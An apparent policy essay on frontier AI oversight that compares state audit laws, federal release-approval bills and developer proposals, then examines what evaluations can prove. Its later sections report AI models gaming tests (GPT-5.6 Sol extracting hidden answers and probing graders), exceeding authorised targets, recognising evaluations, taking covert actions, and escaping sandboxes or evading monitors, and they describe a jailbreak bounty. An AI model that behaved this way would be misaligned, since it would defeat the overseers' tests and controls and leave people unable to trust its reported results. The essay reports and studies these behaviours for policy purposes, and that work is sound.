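An independent auditor is of little use without access. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) reported that METR complained in 2024 of "limited access" in one of its evaluations. Developers have since become more willing to provide access, at least in public. Anthropic's June 2026 framework for legislation would give an evaluator the company's most capable models, its unredacted risk reports and reasonable answers to questions. The evaluator would publish its own review, including any disagreement with the company about the level of risk. This arrangement is better than the Illinois rule, under which the developer redacts and publishes the auditor's report.

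Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on careers and AI risk, supports mandatory oversight but concedes that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every AI laboratory in depth (Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*). Ziosi also says California still needs a stronger evaluation ecosystem.

*Trust but Verify* illustrates how small this field is. Since finishing their work on it, one contributor has moved to Anthropic, one adviser to OpenAI, and another contributor to the California office that receives incident reports. Nothing suggests that any of them acted improperly. A strict rule against past or future ties to developers would exclude many of the people who know how to do the auditing. A waiting period before an auditor can join a company it has examined might be a reasonable compromise.

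Miranda Bogen, chief technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, is more concerned with what happens after an auditor finds a fault. Outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", she argues in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), citing the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation. Her argument is supported by the failure of delegated aircraft certification on the 737 MAX, and by the Illinois law, under which a developer can release its next model a month after an auditor finds a serious breach.

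### California's recommendations of November 2026

California's government now wants to go much further. On 18 November 2026, Newsom released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a set of recommendations from the state's Government Operations Agency, with advice from four outside experts. The state would set baseline standards that every large frontier developer must meet, and independent organisations would check compliance during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under these recommendations, a developer could no longer satisfy the law just by following a framework it had written itself.

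Several of the recommendations deal with weaknesses in the existing laws:

| Question | Illinois audit, from 2028 | California's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | Mostly the developer, in its framework | The state |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | Perhaps the state, which should consider assigning auditors |
| Who can disqualify the auditor? | Nobody, since auditors need no licence | The state, by revoking a licence |
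| How often? | Once a year | Continuously |
| What does the state see? | A report that the developer may redact | The auditor's unredacted findings |
| What follows from a fault? | Publication, and perhaps a fine | A court could make proof of compliance a condition of further development |

The last row comes closest to an approval condition. Wiblin explains that the company would have to prove it was complying, rather than the auditor having to prove it wasn't. If the company couldn't, a court could stop it from developing models further until it did. This would still differ from drug approval, because a developer could release models without permission until somebody took it to court.

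The recommendations would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. As Wiblin describes them, they would require companies to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. Contractors and former employees would gain whistleblower protection. The state could cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI, and it could order an emergency shutdown.

The recommendations include a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors, to fund a public computing service called CalCompute. If the surcharge is a percentage of the fee, developers will have a small extra reason to prefer a cheaper audit. A flat charge based on revenue would raise the money without that effect.

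### Objections to the plan

Opponents of state regulation argue that developers can't work under a patchwork of rules. The Los Angeles Times reports that President Trump signed an order in December 2025 aimed at blocking state AI laws for this reason. The argument is fairly weak against the three existing laws because they are so similar, and Illinois will let developers follow an equivalent federal rule. It would be stronger against the November plan. If California and New York each set their own limits for the same dangerous capability, every developer would in practice have to meet the stricter one. California intends to refer to national and international standards, which would help, but no suitable ones exist.

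Some in the industry also fear that modest duties will lead to long delays. OpenAI warned in 2025 that SB 53 could become the "CEQA of AI innovation", a reference to a California environmental law that opponents have used to delay housing for years. The comparison fits SB 53 poorly, because that law doesn't make anyone wait. It fits the new plan better, since a developer that disagreed with its auditor might spend months in court with its work suspended.

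CDT has different worries. A paper that Bogen co-wrote in September warns that regulated companies may capture their examiners, and that expensive requirements can become "regulatory moats" that protect large firms from small competitors. A revenue threshold of $500 million would exempt start-ups but would not address capture. The paper also notes that industry proposals concentrate on catastrophic risk and may neglect civil rights. The California experts' recommendations are similarly limited, leaving out discrimination, job losses and harm to children's mental health. The experts reply that auditors who learn to test for catastrophes will make it easier to test for other harms. That seems plausible for skills such as probing a model's safeguards, but less so for measuring bias in hiring, which takes different data and expertise.

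In January 2026, *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) from the California Legislative Analyst's Office reviewed a bolder design, a proposed ballot initiative to create a commission that would certify frontier companies every year and could sometimes delay an increase in a model's capabilities. Fines could reach 20% of a company's revenue from California. The office expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by fees on the companies it regulated. The November plan would need similar funding for the state to set standards, license auditors and act on their findings.

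None of the plan is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Wiblin expects companies to challenge the resulting laws as violations of free speech or due process, or as attempts to regulate beyond California's borders. He also notes that a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect only in January 2028. An urgent bill could take effect at once but needs two-thirds of both houses. A bill from a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in each house, so they could pass an urgent bill on their own, but a small group of them could demand weaker rules in return for their votes.

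## Bills in Congress that would let the government refuse a release

Three federal proposals would go further than the state laws and let officials stop a release on safety grounds. All three would also create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and require evaluations of advanced models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The proposals differ on who should do the testing and whether a developer needs permission before release.

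### Where the bills stand

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version. A week later she had not released its text, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). In early December Obernolte had still not formally signed on to the revised bill.

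Also on 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. On 2 December they released a discussion draft, which invites comments and is not yet a bill. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, released the MONITOR Act the same week.

Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, so sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. President Trump could well veto such a bill, as he has called the idea that AI will take over the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*,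 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every Democrat voted in favour.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency power

Most of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) resembles the state laws, with duties that grow with the developer's size. The July text requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report when releasing it. A developer that took in over $50 million in the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI must also follow a published safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. The spending test would cover a well-funded start-up whose revenue is below the states' $500 million threshold. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also retain an IVO, licensed by the Commerce Department, for continuing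 assessment.

The IVO judges whether safeguards are good enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, counting both the size and the probability of each. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $300 billion and a 10% chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $200 billion, so the model could pass, though few people would knowingly accept that bet. Averaging gains and losses makes sense for hospital alarms, where a regulator judges thousands of products, but it makes much less sense for a disaster that society might not recover from.

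Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. Each order must state what would end it. Violating an order can cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully is a crime.

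The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The model must do so by helping with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or by escaping control. An imminent catastrophic risk is one that is "present or impending", and the first lawsuit over an order would probably depend on how a judge interprets "imminent". Read literally, the definition requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster could be years away, so almost any dangerous model would qualify. A judge might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and require evidence that an attack was close.

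The bill's coverage could also shrink over time. The official in charge may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If training became twice as efficient every year, after two years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using a quarter of the computation, and the bill would not cover the new model.

Trahan's revision would leave stricter state laws in force. Politico reported that it would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI that helps build its successors. Hashim and colleagues still find it the least prescriptive of the three proposals because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

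### The SAFE AI Act's testers and growth limits

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills.

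The bill's most unusual provision would let CAISI require companies to specify "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development, and to stay within them. As a hypothetical example, a company might promise that each new model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks would be at most ten percentage points higher than the last model's. If the rate rose from 40% to 65%, the company would have to hold the new model back or weaken it.

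A limit on capabilities restricts what matters most, what a model can do, but a developer usually can't tell whether a model exceeds it until after training. An inspector can check a limit on inputs, such as computing power, before training, but more efficient algorithms let developers build more capable models within the same limit. If a company were allowed to double its computing power each year while its algorithms became three times as efficient, its effective computing power would still grow sixfold. With either kind of limit, a company that sets its own has a strong incentive to choose one it expects never to reach, so CAISI would need the power to reject limits that are too high.

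CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" of AI development. This would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research, in which models design and train their successors without people making the decisions.

Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of the Act, including routine testing, would take effect only 18 months after it became law. A developer that released a model every two months would release nine in that time. Testing may also be harder by then. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee.

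The delay gives the government time to write standards and hire evaluators, and late standards have already held up the EU's AI Act. But Congress could give evaluators access to the models as soon as they were hired, without waiting for the standards, so that they could learn how the models work before they had to judge them.

### The MONITOR Act's licence

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising the administration's current approach, although a statute would make public much of what officials now decide privately. IVOs, rather than government staff, would test the models. In September, Schiff (2026) had praised the related idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*.

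| Part | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An imminent catastrophic risk, at any stage | Internal use or public release | Public release |
| Requirement | Follow a framework that meets federal minimums, and avoid imminent catastrophic risk | Meet federal safety standards | Qualify for a licence |
| Evidence | Audits, and continuing assessment by an IVO | Tests by government evaluators | Assessment by an IVO |
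| Decider | The developer, unless the Commerce Secretary intervenes | The Commerce Secretary | The new regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Consequence of refusal | Suspension for 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 | No release | No lawful release |
| Consequence of silence | The model ships | A model that meets the standards ships | The model waits |

Other members of Congress have proposed stricter or narrower schemes. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework, which she has not introduced as a bill, would require AI companies to obtain a federal charter and prove high-risk systems safe in government facilities before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put the Energy Department in charge of testing, according to Biometric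 Update. A narrower measure would have given the government 45 days' access to models before release, but opponents blocked it in the Senate in September.

Senator Maria Cantwell's plans may matter more because she is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and could chair it from January. Her October framework, described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, calls for testing by both government and independent experts, and for audits that verify a developer's safeguards before release.

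### What the developers propose

Khan points out that the main requirements of OpenAI's June blueprint, including CAISI evaluations that carry no veto, depend on test methods and audit standards that don't exist yet, so they can't all start at once. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that on 9 September OpenAI pressed congressional offices to move quickly and pass "foundational AI safety legislation", and that its policy chief, Chris Lehane, called for "meaningful action over policy perfection".

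Under the draft bill that Anthropic has pitched to lawmakers, only a federal judge could halt a model, and only at the Commerce Department's request. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a broader outline. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the outline includes risk assessments before training and internal use, government authority to block unsafe models, and evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access". The outline also suggests a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor.

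Suppose a developer needs four months to build each model and relies on its newest model to help, so it produces three models a year. A 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to about seven months, and the developer would produce fewer than two models a year. If AI later cut the building time to one month, the developer could produce twelve models a year without the wait, but only three with it. The wait would slow development most when self-improvement was fastest, which is when people have the least time to check each new model. The real effect would be smaller, because the developer could keep working with its older model during the wait.

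Amodei says that Anthropic already does many of these things and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Such a law might burden Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, so its details deserve close scrutiny, but a commercial motive doesn't make the safeguards useless. Representative Greg Casar objects that the outline is too weak. He and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, while Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable.

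### A failed test ten days before launch

Suppose a developer large enough to fall under every tier of the FRONTIER Act plans to release a model in ten days. In an outside evaluation, the model breaks into a simulated hospital network even with the model's safeguards on. The examiner needs 60 days to find out whether the danger is real or the test was badly designed.

| Proposal | Who may stop the launch | What they must show | If nobody acts |
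|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, then a written finding | The model ships on day 10 |
| SAFE AI Act, once in full effect | The Commerce Secretary | That the model misses a federal standard or seems unacceptably dangerous | The model ships if it meets the standards |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, by withholding a licence | The developer must qualify | The model waits |
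| OpenAI's blueprint | Only the developer | Nothing, since CAISI can only recommend changes | The model ships once CAISI runs out of time |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Enough to persuade the judge | The model ships on day 10 |
| Amodei's outline | The government | That the model is unsafe | The model ships, but the developer may have to wait before using it to build a successor |

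Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO must refer a model to the Secretary within 72 hours of deciding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that is still unsure does not have to refer the model, although the Secretary can act without a referral. If the Secretary issues a provisional order on day 10, it expires on day 55, five days before the examiner finishes. The Secretary must then either make a written finding on incomplete evidence or allow the release. The developer's own framework might still forbid the release, and violating it could cost $1 million a day.

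During the SAFE AI Act's first 18 months, whether the government could refuse a release would depend on the Act's emergency power. Rep. Sara Jacobs describes this power in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) as covering models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". One failed test in a simulated hospital might not meet that standard.

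Anthropic's draft would require the government to go before a judge within ten days. If ordinary court rules applied, the judge could block the release for 14 days and, for good reason, for 14 more, until day 38. The government would then normally have to show that it was likely to win its case, with 22 days of testing left.

The MONITOR Act would give the examiner enough time, but it would delay the release by 50 days. At the earlier example's benefit of $0.2 billion a month, this delay would cost about $0.33 billion. If the failed test meant a 20% chance of a $50 billion loss, and the examination would catch half of such dangers, waiting would save $5 billion on average. But if a model had passed its early tests and had only a 0.5% chance of causing that loss, waiting would save an average of $0.125 billion, less than half of what the delay would cost.

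A default rule could take account of this difference. If the examiner did not respond, the rule could allow the release of a model that had passed its first tests and hold back one that had failed any of them. An overloaded examiner would then mainly delay models that had already given cause for concern. Developers would have an incentive to choose easy first tests, so someone else would have to choose them.

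### Government or private testers

Supporters of private testers argue that a market can adapt faster than a government agency. According to Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who answer for real-world outcomes. Under the July FRONTIER bill, each IVO would propose its own tests, and the Commerce Department would license it only if every part of its plan was adequate. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

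This gives an IVO a reason to be strict, but perhaps only after something has gone wrong. Until then, a developer could hire whichever licensed IVO has the easier tests. Government evaluators aren't paid by the developer and can use classified information about weapons or hacking. But they are hard to recruit, and they answer to a cabinet secretary who may be under political pressure. Placing five of them at each of ten companies, at $500,000 per evaluator, would cost $25 million a year, well above the $15 million Sexton gives for CAISI's whole budget.

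The best arrangement may be for government staff to test for weapons and hacking while private auditors check security, record-keeping and management. The market for private audits is likely to grow in any case. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### A federal floor or ceiling

Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a federal AI law that would override state laws, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Trahan agreed partly because of what Mythos could do. Their July bill would have barred states from imposing new requirements on frontier developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. It was aimed at the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and would also have blocked much of California's November plan.

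Trahan's revision would override only weaker state laws, and the SAFE AI Act would also let states set stricter rules. Lawyers call a federal minimum a floor and a federal limit a ceiling. If Congress required developers to report incidents within 72 hours, either kind of rule would override California's existing 15-day deadline. The state's proposed 48-hour deadline would be allowed under a floor but not under a ceiling.

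Other comparisons would be harder. A state might require reports within 48 hours but only for incidents that injured someone, while the federal law allowed 72 hours but also covered near misses. Neither law would clearly be stricter. Congress could avoid many disputes by having courts compare individual duties instead of whole laws.

At a panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, warned that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses. That is a fair point about laws on AI use, but the frontier bills place their heaviest duties on companies that spend billions. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, criticised a proposal to override state laws for three years, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". He would leave catastrophic risks that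 cross state lines to the federal government and let states keep their powers over matters such as fraud and children's safety.

Whether federal law should cap state requirements depends on how strong the federal law is. If it mainly requires paperwork, a cap would stop states from doing better and give the public little in return. If the federal government thoroughly tests and licenses each model, there is a stronger case for making its decision the only one, just as states don't certify airliners again after the FAA has done so. The July version of the FRONTIER Act capped state requirements without requiring approval before release, which served states that wanted stronger rules poorly.

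### When a judge gets involved

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop a model before having to defend the decision. The developer could request a quick administrative hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to federal court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order. This process is a clear improvement on the private letter used to take Fable 5 offline in June.

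The bill would also allow federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. That might not prevent another export control order, because the Commerce Department could say its aim was instead to keep technology from foreign military services. A clearer rule would cover any order whose main effect was to take a model off the American market.

Anthropic's draft would require a judge's approval before the government could block a release. This protects developers better from political pressure, but how quickly the government could act would depend on how fast its lawyers could prepare a case as the launch approached. American merger law provides for both court review and time to prepare. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, and officials can extend the wait by demanding more information. If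 officials still object, they generally have to ask a federal judge to block the merger. A similar wait for AI models would give an examiner time to gather evidence while leaving the final decision to a judge.

### Whether a licence restrains speech

A prior restraint is an official ban on speech before anyone publishes it, and American courts are especially suspicious of such bans. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government claimed this would harm national security. If releasing a model counts as speech, the MONITOR Act's licence could be challenged as a prior restraint.

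Courts have sometimes protected software as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that requiring a licence to publish encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so it has little force as precedent. The panel had stressed that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. People rarely read a model's billions of weights for that purpose, so the argument for protecting them as speech is weaker.

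*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is more helpful to the government. Another federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It accepted that the program was partly speech but applied a more lenient test because the order targeted what the program did. The same reasoning could support a rule about a model's ability to break into computers, but not one about its political answers.

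The default rule may matter here too. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide within a short, fixed period, must bear the burden of proof, and must get a prompt ruling from a court. If those conditions applied to AI models, a regulator could not leave an application unanswered. Anthropic's draft would meet the conditions most easily because it requires the government to go to a judge. The MONITOR Act would be legally safer with a firm deadline and quick access to a court, even if the model still could not be released until the judge decided.

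## What tests can prove about a frontier model

Whoever decides on a release, whether a judge, a regulator or the developer itself, needs evidence about the model. An approval condition can demand three kinds:

| Evidence | What goes in | What comes out | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | The model, a set of tasks, tools, and a budget of time and computing power | A score to compare with a threshold | Whether the model needs stronger safeguards |
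| Safeguard test | The model as customers will get it, and people or programs trying to get past its protections | The attacks that worked and the effort they took | Whether the safeguards are good enough for release |
| Safety case | Results from both kinds of test, plus facts about training, security and use | A written argument that the risk is acceptable for a stated use | Whether to go ahead, and under what conditions |

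### From a score to a decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires expensive safeguards for models that reach its "High" level, so the company has a reason to want a low score.

It is hard to tell from a test score whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model is rated High in biology and chemistry if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create known threats. Testing this directly would mean helping a novice make a weapon, so evaluators have to use safer tasks, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. If a model finds 80% of the mistakes, someone must still judge whether it could help a novice make a weapon from start to finish, and the framework doesn't detail how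 its evaluations work.

A model's success in these tests proves more than its failure. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can. If it doesn't, the examiner learns only that the testers couldn't get it to with the tools and time they had. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers' policies call for evaluations that bring out a model's full capabilities, typically during training and both before and after deployment. These evaluations could be expensive for a small developer. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies behind the frontier, starts with cheap tests and "pre-hazard" thresholds.

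Safeguard tests are often contests. *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (Agentic Phenomenology, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt that would get GPT-5.5 to answer all five questions in a biology set from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. Testing ran from late April to late July 2026. OpenAI could use a winning prompt to find and fix a weakness. If nobody won, any weakness would be hard to find for people competing for a $25,000 prize, but a government laboratory might still find it. The findings were confidential, so the public could learn little from the contest either way.

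### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose an examiner puts 300 dangerous requests to a model and it refuses them all. Its true failure rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that reasonably fits the result, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

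p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. So 300 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. One failure in n trials would raise the bound to about 4.7/n.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 10 million risky requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
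| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | One in a million | 10 |

A score of 0% therefore means little without the number of trials. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. That is a large improvement, but the true rate for Astra could be as high as 3% if the test had 100 trials, or 0.3% if it had 1,000.

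Three million trials are feasible if each one is short. 1,000 copies of a model would finish in about two days if each trial took one minute, but would need more than two and a half years if each took eight hours. Grading errors also add work. An automated grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would leave people about 300 answers to check, and one that misses half the real failures would double the number of trials needed.

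### Attackers do not choose at random

The 3/n bound assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the way people will use the model. Attackers break both assumptions, because they learn from each refusal and keep changing a prompt until it works.

If one prompt in ten million gets past a model's refusals, an examiner who draws three million prompts at random has only a 26% chance of hitting one. An attacker who finds such a prompt can reuse it, and so can anyone who reads about it online. For them the failure rate is close to 100%, even though the examiner's test showed a rate below one in a million.

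Test trials may not be independent even without an attacker. If an examiner asks ten questions 100 times each, and the model always answers a given question the same way, the test amounts to ten trials, not 1,000. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 26% instead of 0.3%.

For deliberate attacks, reporting how much skilled work it took to get past the safeguards is more useful than reporting a failure rate. A test can support the claim that ten experts failed to get through in two weeks, but not the stronger claim that the failure rate is below one in a million.

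Engineers ran into a similar limit with aircraft software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no practical amount of testing could show that such software fails as rarely as it must. Aviation's target is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Under the 3/n bound, showing that software meets this target would take three billion hours without such a failure.

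They also considered two ways around the problem. One was to project how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but this also required far too much testing. The other was to have separate teams write different versions of a program. If two versions each failed once in 32,000 hours, independently, both would fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. But proving that their failures were independent would take an enormous amount of testing. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson (1986), 27 separately written versions of one program failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

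OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection, so that if one fails, the others may prevent or limit the harm. This is sensible design, but developers can't simply multiply the layers' failure rates to estimate how often all of them will fail. If a model escapes its sandbox (an isolated test environment) once in 1,000 attempts and evades monitoring once in 1,000, an examiner can't conclude that it will do both only once in a million, because a model skilled enough to escape the sandbox may also be unusually good at evading the monitor.

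### One model, three time horizons

Evaluators have to decide what counts as a success before they can calculate a model's success rate. METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and calculates the horizon from its success rate.

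When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to mark its work. The time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
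|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

If a law required approval for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, Sol would be exempt under METR's usual method but would need approval under the other two.

METR's usual method makes sense as a measure of skill, since a model that copies the answer hasn't done the task. But a safety examiner should also care about the cheating, because finding and exploiting flaws in a test environment takes some of the same skills as breaking into other systems. A law could set the scoring rule in advance and require examiners to report cheating separately, so that neither the developer nor the regulator can pick whichever score suits them afterwards.

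METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement. That judgement seems reasonable, but a regulator would have trouble defending it in court if the threshold was a time horizon. An earlier test, of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was easier to interpret. METR estimated the model's time horizon at between 75 and 350 minutes, which fitted the trend and its other evidence, and judged the model a low-risk improvement.

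The June test also took place under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The software around the model

A model takes a test through a harness, the software that passes it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, show how much the harness can affect a model's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for two harnesses. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

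| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter than at the highest with the Standard harness. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported this effect in GPT-5.6 Sol, whose scores tripled when OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed conversations.

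Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from a different harness, the Standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage made this mistake. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies fairly, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with its maker's features.

A model's score on a hacking test can depend on the harness, as it does on ARC-AGI-3, although ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure danger. If the threshold were 80%, the same model could fall below it with one harness and above it with another. An examiner who wants to know the risk should use the strongest harness that a user could plausibly build, since some users will build it. Outside testing has an advantage here, because a developer that wants a low score has little reason to look for a better harness.

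In November 2026 OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. It wants to base them on perplexity and other evaluations, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of eight. The measure needs no elaborate harness and leaves little room for the kind of cheating METR found. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code. Perplexity may help track progress, but a regulator could hardly refuse a release because of it.

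### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen once sold diesel cars that engineers had programmed to recognise an official emissions test and reduce pollution until the test was over. AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning it had an 83% chance of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. The experiment shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they do so unprompted or behave differently as a result.

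Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. Their study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. Across 26 evaluations, the model's rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers showed that being aware of this made it less likely to act covertly. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

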